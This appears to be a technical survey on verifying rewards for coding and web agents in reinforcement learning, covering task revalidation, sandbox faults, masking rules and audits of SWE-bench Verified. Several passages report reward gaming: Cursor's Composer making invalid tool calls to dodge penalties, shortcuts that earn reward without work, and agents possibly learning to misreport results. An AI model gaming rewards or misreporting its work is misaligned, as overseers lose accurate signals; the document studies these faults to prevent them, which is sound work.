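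ThinkingBox grades most tasks only on the final records, but for 30 of the 507 it also checks the agent's closing message, including whether it matches what the agent did. Kundu and Milletari trained a 27-billion-parameter model on tasks outside the benchmark, using the ThinkingBox checks as a reward. After 50 training steps, the number of benchmark tasks the model completed in all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107.

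### The case for training on live services

Some researchers prefer live sites because stored data covers only a small part of a changing web. In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on about 2,200 live-web tasks. After learning from recorded examples, the model averaged 52.0% on three live benchmarks, and reinforcement learning on live sites raised this to 68.4%.

A snapshot can also go out of date. If a company has replaced its chief executive since the snapshot was taken, the verifier will reward the old name and penalise an agent that gives the new one. Agents may also learn quirks of the copy, such as a shop search that accepts only exact product names. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports that agents trained on static or simulated web data consistently did worse than those trained with live search. But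 these were published agents from different teams, so other differences in their training may explain part of the gap.

OpenWebRL largely avoids the lamp problem because its judge reads the agent's screenshots and action log instead of visiting the site later. The judge is a language model, and with a weak one, training rewards rose while scores on real tasks fell. A specially trained judge agreed with GPT-4.1 on 89.8% of 500 attempts, but this figure doesn't measure how often either model was right.

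Agents on live sites still run into pop-ups, blocked visits and network failures. OpenWebRL retries failed page loads and records whether the site or the agent caused the failure. It also discards groups of attempts that all received the same reward, which helps when a site is down for every attempt. If a site blocks only one attempt in an otherwise successful group and the team doesn't remove that attempt, it gets zero under the stated reward rule and does the same harm as a flaky test.

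Most objections to snapshots have practical answers. A task can state its date so that the correct answer doesn't change, as in "Who ran the company on 1 November 2023?" *CORE* uses a Wikipedia snapshot from that day. The agent also needs to know the date, or it may reasonably answer for the present.

A team can also refresh its copies periodically by recapturing the sites with a system like WebAnything. Each refresh can break tasks or change their answers, so the team has to repeat its validation and finish any attempts already under way on the old version. If the team keeps that version, it can regrade old attempts later.

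Using several versions of a site makes it harder for an agent to rely on one layout. *TimeWarp* (2026) tests web agents on versions that represent different periods of the web's history. Another precaution is to train on a snapshot and test on the live web, as in *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026). If scores fall much more on the live web than on new tasks that use the snapshot, the agent has probably learned something specific to the snapshot.

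Some evidence suggests that stored data can be enough for training. The research agent in *OffSeeker* (2026) trained entirely offline and performed well for its size on six benchmarks, though it used live search during the tests. Training on recorded attempts from Xie and colleagues' copies raised a model's success rate by 13.3 percentage points on WebArena-Verified and by 9.9 on REAL. But WebArena-Verified uses copied sites, and so does REAL according to *WAREX* (2025), so these gains don't show how well the skills carry over to live sites.

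The choice between a live site and a fixed copy also depends on the task. An agent can read public pages on live sites if the team saves what the agent saw. Tasks such as buying lamps or booking rooms need a copy, because thousands of practice attempts on a live site would place real orders.

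## Prime Intellect's revalidation of open training sets

Many teams train on tasks that others built and inherit the faults in them. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* (July 2026) describes how the company checked public tasks before offering them for reinforcement learning. The company, which also hosts sandboxes for training agents, had gathered 23 collections with about 365,000 tasks in coding, command-line work and web research. *Scaling Agentic RL* gives before-and-after counts for five of the coding collections.

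### One run with the fix and one without

The basic check needs no AI model. For each task, Prime Intellect's tool uses two separate sandboxes:

```
reference-fix run:  set up task -> apply reference fix -> grade -> must pass
no-edit run:        set up task -> grade -> must not pass
```

Both runs are needed because a container in which every test crashes still produces the expected failure in the no-edit run, and a verifier that accepts anything still produces the expected pass in the reference-fix run. The runs need separate sandboxes because the reference-fix run could leave something behind, such as a compiled copy of the fixed program, that would let the untouched code pass in the no-edit run.

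Both runs use the same grading code as training. Prime Intellect kept each collection's own test commands and result parsers, which for SWE-rebench V2 meant copying about 3,600 lines of parsing code, but it changed when the agent can see the tests. R2E-Gym's images, for example, leave the tests in a readable folder, so Prime Intellect hides them while the agent works and restores them for grading. If it restored the wrong files, correct work would fail, and the reference-fix run would show it.

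The no-edit run mostly guards against false acceptances, but it also protects some honest reports. Suppose an agent gives up on a bug and truthfully reports that the bug isn't fixed. If the verifier passes the untouched code, a claim check would treat the bug as fixed and mark the report as false.

Prime Intellect retried failed reference-fix runs up to ten times to separate tasks that fail sometimes from those that always fail, and made independent second passes to catch unstable results. It also made several no-edit passes, which catch more of the tasks whose untouched code sometimes passes. If the untouched code passes one run in five, the task has an 80% chance of going undetected in a single no-edit run but only a 51% chance in three.

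### How much each collection lost

| Collection | Tasks before | Tasks after | Share dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 1.2% |
| SWE-Lego | 4,432 | 4,323 | 2.5% |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 14.8% |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 52.5% |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 | 80.4% |

The collections started from different points and Prime Intellect didn't treat them all the same way, so the last column isn't a ranking of their quality.

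Most of the 56 tasks dropped from R2E-Gym had timing-dependent or network-dependent tests for aiohttp or tornado, two Python networking libraries. Prime Intellect checked SWE-Lego in the same way but gives no breakdown of the tasks it dropped. Both collections had already been filtered. The R2E-Gym tasks are a curated subset, and the 4,432 SWE-Lego tasks are the ones labelled as resolved, so presumably an agent had already passed their tests.

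Prime Intellect explains its exclusions from Scale-SWE only with the general reasons it gives for all its exclusions: broken images, tests that need the network, expected outputs that no longer match, and tasks an agent can pass without changing the code.

Multi-SWE covers seven languages, including Java, Rust and C++. Its remaining tasks passed two reference-fix runs and a no-edit filter. Prime Intellect doesn't report how many tasks failed each check, so the total doesn't show how many of the removed tasks would have penalised correct work and how many would have accepted incorrect work.

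Prime Intellect removed four-fifths of the tasks in SWE-rebench V2, but the share that was faulty may be smaller. It dropped whole languages in which the images were broken on a large scale, including any working tasks in those languages. It then made two independent reference-fix passes over the rest and removed flaky tasks. It doesn't name the dropped languages or give their share of the loss.

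Missing images explain almost none of the loss. Prime Intellect also publishes a nearly complete copy of Badertdinov and colleagues' dataset, and its notes list only three tasks whose images no longer exist. An image can therefore be available but useless for training, and a team will discover this only by running the tests.

Some of the published tasks have a visible fault of this kind. In one, the agent must make Box, a PHP tool, support two newer versions of PHP. One of the tests that must go from failing to passing is for an unrelated parser, and its recorded name ends in `[0.12 ms]`, the time it took to run. The test probably passed both before and after the reference fix but took a slightly different time, so the pipeline treated it as a new test. If the verifier compares names exactly, a correct solution can pass only if that test takes 0.12 milliseconds again. A Kotlin task has a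 similar problem, with what looks like a memory address in the name of a required test. The original pipeline ran the tests only once in each state, so it couldn't expose either fault, but running them again with the reference fix probably would.

After validation, the five collections hold 34,554 tasks, less than a tenth the size of the full catalogue. Prime Intellect is still extending the checks to other collections. For TMax, a collection of 14,600 command-line tasks, it reports only that every sandbox started and completed its setup, which does not show whether the tasks accept correct answers.

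### Tasks that fail and then pass

Retrying failures is a sensible way to diagnose them, but whether it is a sensible way to select tasks depends on what happens to a task that fails at first and passes later. Prime Intellect doesn't state this outright. It writes that 4,522 R2E-Gym tasks "pass 10×-retry gold validation" (*gold* means the reference fix), which suggests that a later pass was enough. But a diagram of the process lists flaky tests among the reasons for dropping tasks, and the company explicitly removed them for SWE-rebench V2. The rule may have differed between collections.

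If one pass is enough to keep a task, the task is removed only when every try fails. A verifier that rejects the reference fix half the time would reject it ten times in a row in about one in 1,000 cases, so the task would almost certainly stay. The next table uses the rerun formula from the Qiskit section to show, for several rules, how the chance that a task stays in the collection depends on how often its verifier rejects the reference fix.

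| Rule for keeping a task | Rejects 90% of the time | 50% | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run must pass | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| Any of ten tries may pass | 65% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Two runs must both pass | 1% | 25% | 81% | 98% |
| Three runs must all pass | 0.1% | 12.5% | 73% | 97% |
| Five runs must all pass | 0.001% | 3% | 59% | 95% |

Under the any-pass rule, allowing ten tries lets more flaky tasks through than allowing one. A second validation round helps only if it is stricter. If both rounds allowed ten tries, a task that fails half the time would still survive both 99.8% of the time.

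*BeyondSWE* applies a much stricter rule to its five test runs. Before the reference fix, the tests for the requested change must fail and the others must pass. After the fix, all of them must pass. If the pipeline makes five runs before the fix and five after, a test that should always pass is run ten times, and one that fails 10% of the time would still have a 35% chance of passing all ten.

For three of the four kinds of task in *BeyondSWE*, setup and these runs cut about 10,800 candidates to about 2,000. The count doesn't separate flaky tests from projects that never installed properly, and the failed installs may well account for most of the loss. Human reviewers then cut the 2,000 to 450.

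In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) had engineers build each environment by hand. They then ran the tests with the reference fix "several times" and dropped any task that didn't pass consistently. Without the number of runs, we can't work out how much flakiness this check would miss. For example, three runs would keep nearly three-quarters of the tasks whose tests fail in a tenth of runs.

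The any-pass rule also removes the wrong tasks, at least for training with GRPO. It discards tasks whose verifiers reject every solution, while keeping tasks whose verifiers reject correct solutions half the time. The first kind only wastes computing time, because the agent learns nothing from it, but the second adds the same harmful noise as any other flaky test.

A verifier that fails every solution does more damage when a team uses it to check whether agents report their results truthfully. It penalises every agent that fixes the bug and says so, and accepts the report of an agent that fixes the bug but says it remains, so agents could learn to deny their own successes.

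Suppose 20 of 1,000 tasks have verifiers that reject correct work half the time, and the other 980 are sound. If agents solve all the tasks equally often, a rule that keeps the 20 gives a false-penalty rate of 1%. A rule that requires five passes would, on average, leave fewer than one of the 20 and lower the rate to about 0.03%.

Retries are still worth allowing, because a failed image download or a brief outage isn't evidence against the task, and counting such failures would throw away sound tasks. The team can rerun a task when the sandbox breaks before the tests finish, but it should count every run in which they finish, require all of those runs to pass, and store the numbers of passes and completed runs with the task. A record of "7 passes in 10" is more useful than the word "verified" because another team can apply its own threshold to it.

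Selection also makes the results look better than they are, because the kept tasks were chosen for having no failures in those runs. To estimate how much flakiness remains, a team needs to run the reference fix once more on every kept task and count the failures before removing any tasks. For example, if 18 of R2E-Gym's 4,522 tasks failed that run, the average failure rate would be about 0.4%. Prime Intellect publishes no such figure. It trained the model GLM-4.5-Air on Scale-SWE but reports no comparison run on the unchecked tasks, so the benefit of validation to training is also unmeasured.

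### Validation on another platform

A task that passes on one company's machines can fail on another's. Together AI's *coderforge preview* lists 4,216 R2E-Gym tasks as valid in that company's environment, 306 fewer than Prime Intellect kept. The companies may have started from different lists or used different rules, so the gap may not be entirely due to their machines. Epoch AI's benchmark results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, covers the 484 of 500 tasks that the research group validated on its own infrastructure.

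One problem clearly comes from Prime Intellect's own system, which currently can't convert the images for 68 SWE-rebench V2 tasks into its format. The company leaves these tasks out of its filtered sets but keeps them in its full copy because it may fix the problem, and another team might be able to use all 68.

A team should therefore treat someone else's list of validated tasks as a good starting point and repeat the validation runs on the system it will train with. Prime Intellect has released its validation command, which makes this fairly easy. The team should also date its results, since outside services can change even when the images don't.

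Epoch AI notes that its missing tasks could shift scores if they are unusually hard or easy. In the extreme case, a model that solved all 484 included tasks but would have failed the 16 missing ones would score 100% instead of 96.8%. Losing 56 tasks from R2E-Gym hardly matters for training, but the filtered SWE-rebench V2 gives an agent no practice in the languages that Prime Intellect removed.

### Correct solutions that differ from the reference

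All these runs test the verifier on a single solution. A task from Badertdinov and colleagues' dataset shows how much they can miss. A user of cxx, a library that lets Rust and C++ code work together, asked for a way to add items to a list from Rust and called it `push_back`. The developer added it as `push`. The dataset lists no tests that pass on the unfixed code, presumably because the updated tests call `push` and nothing compiles without it.

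The no-edit run therefore fails and the reference-fix run passes, as they should. But an agent that did what the user asked and named the method `push_back` would fail every test on every run. The dataset gives the expected name in a separate description of the interface. A team that trains on the task has to include that description in the agent's instructions, or the verifier will penalise a reasonable reading of the request.

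Prime Intellect acknowledges that its method can't find such faults, because "the original patch passes its own tests by definition". Its examples of these faults are tests that require specific wording in an error message, a particular name for a private helper function or an exact form for a returned value. It expects these false penalties to add noise to large training runs, and mentions an internal project called Agentic Judging that is meant to reduce them.

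Deng and colleagues tried to prevent the problem when they wrote the tasks. The instructions list requirements based on the tests and give any class or function names the tests expect. Reviewers also checked the tests for the requested change and removed any that were irrelevant or too broad. This makes the verifier fairer without weakening the remaining tests, but the agent no longer has to work out the parts of the design that the instructions specify.

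The grading setup can also cause correct solutions to fail when they differ from the reference fix. In *BeyondSWE*, the evaluator copies the agent's code changes into a fresh container so that leftover files and altered settings can't affect the score. A correct solution can then fail if it relies on a package the agent installed in its own sandbox, as with the Go packages described earlier. Prime Intellect still grades work in the agent's own sandbox but plans to use a separate one to prevent tampering. It will then have to decide whether agents may add packages and, if so, how to get those packages into the grading sandbox.

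## KAT-Coder and LEGO-RL: finding sandbox failures while training runs

Some faults appear only once thousands of sandboxes are running, so checking tasks before training can't reveal them. Kuaishou ran into such faults early in training KAT-Coder-V2, the model before KAT-Coder-V2.5. Some training runs crashed, but more often the reward rose very slowly. According to *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*, the team first blamed the learning algorithm and put a lot of work into tuning its settings and trying other versions, but this didn't solve the problem.

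The team then audited a sample of early rollouts and found that about 16% contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox. Many of these failures were rare and hard to reproduce. In the worst cases, a single fault left the output of roughly the next 40 steps empty. The agent then can't read files or see test results, but the training algorithm still treats the final reward as a measure of its work.

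### What the team repaired

The team sorted the faults into those that made sandboxes unstable and those that made them give wrong results. In its main example of instability, training downloaded many large container images at once, which filled about 95% of the machines' disks at peak times. The machines then cleared out old data almost continuously, which slowed some sandboxes so much that they timed out. Timeouts spoiled 6% to 7% of all rollouts. The team began deleting images as soon as the next training steps were unlikely to need them. Disk use fell to about 60%, and timeouts then spoiled less than 1% of rollouts.

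The main example of wrong results came from a bug in the team's own software. When the software started a remote sandbox, it set some environment variables (named settings that programs read) that could override the system's own. Some verifiers then read the wrong values, which corrupted the verdicts on 6% to 7% of samples. Fixing the bug brought this share below 1% too. Such a bug is easy to miss because the verifier can still finish and return a normal-looking verdict.

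If these two faults rarely affected the same rollout, they account for most of the 16%. After all the repairs, the overall figure was below 2% and training collapsed about a tenth as often. The team reports no controlled comparison, so other changes from the same period may have helped.

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) saw a similarly large effect in *Explore More, Drift Less*, where they trained an agent on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps. Early runs stalled at a score of about 47% because the environment was silently corrupting its own state. After the researchers isolated the attempts from each other and replaced unhealthy server processes, comparable runs reached 73% to 74%. The researchers can't say how much of the gain came from fewer false penalties and how much from losing fewer attempts.

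### Why 16% is not the false-penalty rate

The audit counted rollouts with a fault, whatever their reward, whereas a false-penalty rate covers only correct attempts.

Suppose a team runs 1,000 rollouts, of which 400 do correct work and 160 have a sandbox fault. If every fault hits an attempt that was wrong or that recovers, the faults add nothing to the false-penalty rate. If all 160 hit correct attempts that then lose their reward, the rate is 40%. If the faults strike at random, they hit about 64 correct attempts, and if half of those lose their reward, the rate is about 32 in 400, or 8%.

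Some faults also produce false acceptances. Kuaishou's team writes that the bad environment variables effectively flipped rewards, but doesn't say how often in each direction. An agent that gets no output for 40 steps may never finish the job. The penalty for that incomplete work isn't false by the usual definition, but it still teaches the agent nothing useful.

The team could have measured the false-penalty rate by taking a random sample of all its rollouts, regrading the saved files in a repaired sandbox, and counting how many correct rollouts had originally received no reward.

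### LEGO-RL's list of faults

*LEGO-RL* is a framework for training coding agents, built by Huawei and the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Its developers list six ways in which their rewards went wrong. Three were shortcuts that agents could take to earn a reward without doing the work. The other three came from the environment:

| Fault | Likely effect | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier applies the reference fix itself | Agents pass without fixing anything | Remove the task, and raise an alert if such rewards appear in training |
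| The verifier needs the network | An outage fails correct work | Store everything grading needs in the image |
| The repository build is incomplete | Correct work can't pass | Stop at the first build error and report a setup failure |

The team measured a rate only for the first fault, which a no-edit run would expose. It affected about 2.5% of the tasks the team inspected. The second defence, storing the grading tools in the image, didn't save time. Median grading time was 3.8 seconds with the stored tools and 2.7 seconds without, but the team kept them because they made the rewards reproducible.

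The third defence separates work that failed from work that nobody could grade. Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) also used verification rules with three outcomes for *iCoder-27B*, a model for chip design and graphics-processor code: pass, fail and unjudged.

LEGO-RL also sets a separate time limit for each stage of a rollout. Times from 3,699 training rollouts show why:

| Stage | Median | 99th percentile |
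|---|---|---|
| Sandbox setup | 7.7 s | 275 s |
| Agent's work | 708 s | 2,801 s |
| Verification | 4.1 s | 929 s |

Setup and verification are usually quick but occasionally take many minutes. With a single limit of 3,000 seconds for the whole rollout, an agent that finished correctly in 2,200 seconds would lose its reward if verification then took 900. Setting a separate limit for each stage prevents this and shows which stage overran.

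### How masking works

When a fault has already spoiled a rollout, the team can *mask* it, which means giving it zero weight in the training update. In simplified form, the update from a group of G attempts at one task is

update = (1/G) × Σ wᵢ × Aᵢ × gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the change to the model that would make attempt i more likely, and Aᵢ is how far the attempt's reward is above or below the group's average. The weight wᵢ is 0 if the attempt is masked and 1 otherwise. LEGO-RL's full formula also rescales the scores and limits how much one update can change the model.

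The masked attempt has to stay out of the average as well. Take the earlier group of eight correct attempts in which one wrongly gets a zero. If the team masks that attempt only after calculating the average, the other seven still get a score of +1/8 each. The correct score uses only the valid attempts:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (Σ wⱼrⱼ) / (Σ wⱼ)

The average is now 1 and all seven scores are zero. LEGO-RL leaves spoiled attempts out of both the average and the update, as do Pu and colleagues. So does *ClawGym II* (2026), which trains agents through unmodified agent software.

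Masking discards the whole attempt, and a LEGO-RL rollout takes about 15 minutes on average. *Belayer* (2026) instead describes returning the sandbox and the model's text to the same earlier step and continuing from there. Both have to go back together, or the text will include edits that no longer exist in the sandbox. The method handles only failures that the system detects, so it wouldn't help with a fault that silently corrupts results.

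### Three rules for what to mask

Teams disagree about which attempts to mask. LEGO-RL masks infrastructure failures but keeps attempts that reach their turn or token limit, since these are incomplete but valid. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) masks only container and server failures. *AgentCPM-Explore* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026), which trained a small web-research model, also masks some of the agent's own mistakes.

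| What happened | *LEGO-RL* | Song and colleagues | *AgentCPM-Explore* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A container or server failed | Mask | Mask | Remove a failed attempt or make its reward neutral |
| The agent used up its turns or tokens | Keep the verdict | Grade the files and give half reward if correct | Drop failures above a set number of turns |
| Time ran out | Mask | Grade the files and give half reward if correct | Treat slow tool responses as environmental faults |

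Song and colleagues chose their rule after finding many false penalties. Early in training, about 20% of attempts ran out of time, turns or tokens before the agent submitted its fix, and they received no reward. When the researchers graded the files these agents had left, 24.3% solved the task, so roughly 5% of all attempts were correct but unrewarded. Many of these agents had kept checking a fix that already worked, or written tests stricter than necessary.

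The new rule submits the files automatically when a limit ends the attempt, and a correct fix then earns 0.5 instead of 1. The rule still penalises a slow but correct attempt when the rest of its group finishes on time, which the researchers intend. After every turn, the agent sees how many turns it has left, so it can plan for the turn limit.

They also tried the rule used to train DeepSWE, an earlier coding model. That rule gives every cut-off attempt zero reward and masks it. The average reward kept falling until training collapsed. Song and colleagues suggest that the rule suited DeepSWE because that model started reinforcement learning without their preliminary training and practised on easier tasks. Their comparison changed both the masking and the reward for cut-off attempts, so it doesn't show which change mattered.

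*AgentCPM-Explore* argues that small models are especially vulnerable to misplaced penalties, and that dropping a doubtful attempt is safer than trying to work out what went wrong. It masks attempts that fail because, for example, a tool call is missing a bracket or the model repeated itself until it was cut off. Removing either the format filter or the length filter lowered performance and made the model's outputs much less varied. The paper reports no matching experiment for environmental faults, although training under an earlier setup collapsed quickly when those faults were common.

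### Logging the cause of a failure

Any of these rules depends on knowing why an attempt ended. The tool software for *AgentCPM-Explore* gives each failure a standard code. `INVALID_PARAMS` usually points to the agent and `SERVICE_UNAVAILABLE` to the service. But `TIMEOUT` could mean that the server was slow or that the agent started an endless loop, so the log needs more detail. A useful record for a killed process might look like this:

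```
stage                     agent
exit_code                 137
sandbox_peak_mb           1840
sandbox_kill_mb           6144
machine_free_mb           12
other_sandboxes_killed    5
last_command              pytest tests/
```

This sandbox was far below its memory limit, but the machine had almost no memory left and killed five other sandboxes at about the same time, so the machine's memory shortage probably caused the crash. If the sandbox had reached its 6,144 MB limit on a machine with plenty of free memory, the agent's own command would be the likely cause. When the cause is unclear from the record, the team can replay the agent's commands in a fresh sandbox on a lightly loaded machine and see whether the crash happens again.

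The logging software should run outside the sandbox, so that a crash can't destroy the record and the agent can't edit it. It also has to wait for all the records to arrive. *ClawGym II* warns that agent software can retry requests in the background, so a request may appear to have finished before the log is complete.

LEGO-RL's dashboard shows how such records help. In one run, the validation reward fell from 0.556 to 0.150, but only 60 of 172 attempts had reached the verifier. The rest seemed to have failed because of a fault in task setup, not because the model had got much worse. In another run, all 1,024 attempts ended after one turn because the software couldn't parse the model's tool calls.

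In a third run, training reward fell similarly, from 0.351 to 0.050, but for a different reason. The average rollout shrank from about 19 turns to one. Setup failures never exceeded 1.6% of rollouts in the steps around the collapse, so they couldn't explain it. The transcripts showed the model had stopped making valid tool calls and was writing shell commands as ordinary text. Masking those rollouts would have hidden a real failure of the model.

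Unrecorded faults can distort comparisons between models too. LEGO-RL compared four sets of training tasks, starting each run from the same model. At first it counted attempts lost to harness failures as zeros, and the four starting scores differed by up to 2.4 percentage points. Counting only tasks that had run reduced the difference to at most 0.8 points. The dashboard can also regrade suspicious zeros outside the training run.

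These logs might not reveal a fault like Kuaishou's environment variables, where the verifier runs normally but returns the wrong answer. One way to catch such a fault is to keep running reference fixes in a small share of the live training sandboxes. If a fault rejected 6.5% of correct solutions at random, 50 such runs would have about a 97% chance of at least one rejection. Long stretches of empty command output should also trigger an alert.

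### When the agent can cause the crash

The main danger of masking is that it can remove a penalty the agent deserves. Cursor trained its coding model, Composer, on interactions with real users and at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the model learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail a task, because this avoided a negative reward. Counting invalid calls as failures fixed the problem.

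This is a serious objection to the format filter in *AgentCPM-Explore*, although that team doesn't report the same behaviour. An agent doesn't need to crash anything on purpose for the bias to appear. Suppose it can solve a task in two ways, each of which works half the time:

| Method | Succeeds | Fails normally | Crashes the sandbox | Success rate after masking crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the data in pieces | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
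| Loads all the data at once | 50% | 10% | 40% | 83% |

The two methods score the same if crashes count as failures, but if the team masks the crashes, the second method looks much better and training will favour it.

Masking only the failed attempts creates another bias. *AgentCPM-Explore* removes failures that it attributes to the environment but doesn't describe doing the same for successes. If a search service goes down during ten attempts and five still reach the answer another way, removing the five failures raises the success rate from 50% to 100%. A team can avoid this by using only the fault record to decide whether an attempt is valid, before looking at its reward.

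The same objection applies to LEGO-RL's rule for time limits. The rule classes timeouts as environmental noise, but an agent can also run out of time because it chose a method that was too slow. Timeouts were the main reason for masking under Claude Code, one of the three harnesses tested, and LEGO-RL doesn't report how many of them the agent caused.

### Limiting the bias

The best answer to these objections is to mask only faults that the agent couldn't have caused. Pu and colleagues follow this rule on AppWorld. An endless loop or a program that exceeds its own memory limit scores zero, like any wrong answer. The system drops an attempt only if the server reports the fault as its own, as when another attempt exhausts the machine's memory. In their separate experiment on software repair, a crash or timeout scored −0.2, while a wrong fix scored zero. This penalty gives the agent a reason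 to avoid crashing, but the agent also loses more when the infrastructure caused the failure.

The system will sometimes attribute a failure to the wrong cause. Pu and colleagues point out that blaming the server for an agent's crash makes the agent look better than it is, and blaming the agent for a server fault creates a false penalty. Replaying a sample of the failures attributed to each would give a rough estimate of how often the system makes either mistake.

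Incomplete attempts should normally stay in training, graded on whatever files the agent left. If an attempt contains a malformed tool call, the team can also limit the penalty to part of the attempt. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) masks the earlier steps of some failed attempts and applies the penalty only to the final step. This could discourage malformed calls without penalising the useful work before them.

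Even correct attribution leaves the sample slightly unbalanced, because long attempts have more time to run into a fault. If a server has a 0.5% chance of failing each minute, about 2% of five-minute attempts will be lost, compared with 22% of 50-minute ones. Masking the lost attempts avoids penalising long ones, but the agent gets less practice at long tasks. The team can rerun the lost attempts to make up for this.

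A team that also checks the agent's report should mask the reward for the report separately from the reward for the work. If the machine fails during verification, the team can then mask only the work reward and still check the report against the saved log.

The team should track the share of attempts that are masked throughout training, broken down by cause, task and harness. LEGO-RL masked 7.1% of attempts with Claude Code, 6.4% with OpenCode and 2.4% with OpenHands, all on the same sandbox system, so a single threshold for every harness would be misleading. A rise within one harness is more informative. If the share goes from 2% to 8% while the machines and tasks stay the same, the agent may have learned to do something that triggers the mask, and someone should read the masked transcripts.

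Pu and colleagues didn't record how many attempts their system dropped. They say they would have liked to repeat the training with every dropped attempt scored as a failure, to see how much their rule affected the result.

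## Human audits of rejected work: SWE-bench Verified and later reviews

A verifier can reject a correct solution even when the sandbox works perfectly and the tests give the same result on every run. Reruns and reference-fix runs can't reveal this error, so someone has to read the task and the rejected work and decide whether the rejection was fair.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that a function ignored its `copy` setting and asked whether they had missed something. The hidden test requires a deprecation warning for the setting, in the exact words the developers chose while discussing their fix. An agent that made the setting work would fail, and so would one that added a warning in its own words.

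### The SWE-bench Verified annotation

The scikit-learn task comes from SWE-bench, the benchmark from which OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified. To find tasks like it, OpenAI recruited 93 developers with Python experience, who first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that its engineers had labelled. Three developers reviewed each of 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, scoring from 0 (no problem) to 3 how unclear the description was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. A score of 2 or 3 meant that the task should be removed.

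OpenAI kept the most severe of the three scores for each task. By that rule, 38.3% of the tasks had unclear descriptions and 61.1% had tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks because of these and other problems, and chose the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

Using the most severe score makes sense for a benchmark, where losing a good task does little harm, but it is a poor way to estimate how common unfair tests are. If each of the three reviewers wrongly objected to 10% of fair tasks, independently of the others, about 27% of fair tasks would get at least one objection. OpenAI thought the filter was probably too strict. It published the individual scores, so anyone who needs a rate can count only the tasks that at least two reviewers objected to.

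### The 2026 re-audit

Even this filter let many unfair tests through. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) re-examined 138 of the 500 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. The review found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

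| Fault | Share of the 138 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require one particular implementation | 35.5% | Tests for pylint, a code checker, import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never names |
| Tests check features that the description omits | 18.8% | The original fix for sympy, an algebra library, dealt with three bugs, but the description covers one |
| Other | 5.1% | – |

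The 59.4% figure is the share of faulty tasks among those OpenAI picked because a model had trouble with them, not among all tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Unfair tests are one cause of such trouble, so picking tasks this way can raise the share that are faulty. Zhang and colleagues measured how strong this effect can be in SWE-Gym. Among the 1,413 tasks from which they drew one of their training sets, the tests reject correct fixes in 71% of the tasks their starting model never solved, compared with 18% of those it sometimes solved.

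The re-audit found 82 faulty tasks, so at least 16.4% of the 500 are faulty. If a fifth of the 362 tasks it did not cover were also faulty, the figure would be about 31%.

In an earlier review, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) made a lower estimate, that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks are invalid. They reviewed 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, judged 14 invalid, and applied that rate to the other tasks that few or none of the systems had solved. They counted any task that most systems solve as sound, but a model can pass an unfair test by remembering the original fix. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description doesn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter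 from a later release of Django.

### Rejections in a random sample

Badertdinov and colleagues started from a random sample instead. They took 300 tasks from SWE-rebench V2, 60 in each of five programming languages, and had seven models attempt each task three times. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded in 25.2% of its attempts. By analysing the transcripts, the researchers identified three problems that came from the tasks:

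- The tests expect a name that the description doesn't give, so a solution that follows the description literally fails.
- The description links to a web page that the agent may not be able to open, so the agent lacks information.
- The fix solves the reported problem but fails tests of other code.

Badertdinov and colleagues point out that the last problem isn't always unfair, because such a failure often means that the fix really did break something. They used what they learned to write a prompt that has a language model label every task in the dataset, so that teams can filter out those with known problems. They don't say how many of the 300 tasks had each problem, although the sample could have been used to estimate rates.

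In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) did count false penalties, but in mathematics, a simpler setting where the verifier compares a model's final answer with a stored one. They had a small model answer each of more than 250,000 problems four times. Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker, rejected 226,000 answers that were in the required format. The researchers counted a rejected answer as correct only if two other language models both accepted it. By this standard, 87,000 (38.5%) were correct. The most common causes of these wrong rejections were ordinary words in one of the two answers, formatting differences such as a missing space, and notation differences such as an interval instead of an inequality.

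The researchers also checked 200 of the 87,000 by hand and agreed with the models on 199. This supports the models' judgements of the 87,000, but it doesn't measure how many correct answers the two models missed among the other 139,000, so 38.5% is, if anything, too low.

This figure is also the share of penalties that are false, which can be much higher than the share of correct work that is penalised. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements in which rule-based checkers rejected 7% to 14% of correct mathematics answers on average, and 42% to 65% of correct answers to general-science questions.

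### Why an audit should sample attempts

Most audits of coding tasks count tasks with an unfair test, but a training team needs to know how many correct attempts its verifier rejects. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) draws this distinction using *SWE-ABS* (2026), a project that added stricter tests to SWE-bench Verified. The *SWE-ABS* team inspected the new tests and found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks were tied to details of the reference fix. *SWE-ABS* calls this proportion a false-negative rate, but it is the share of tasks with a bad test.

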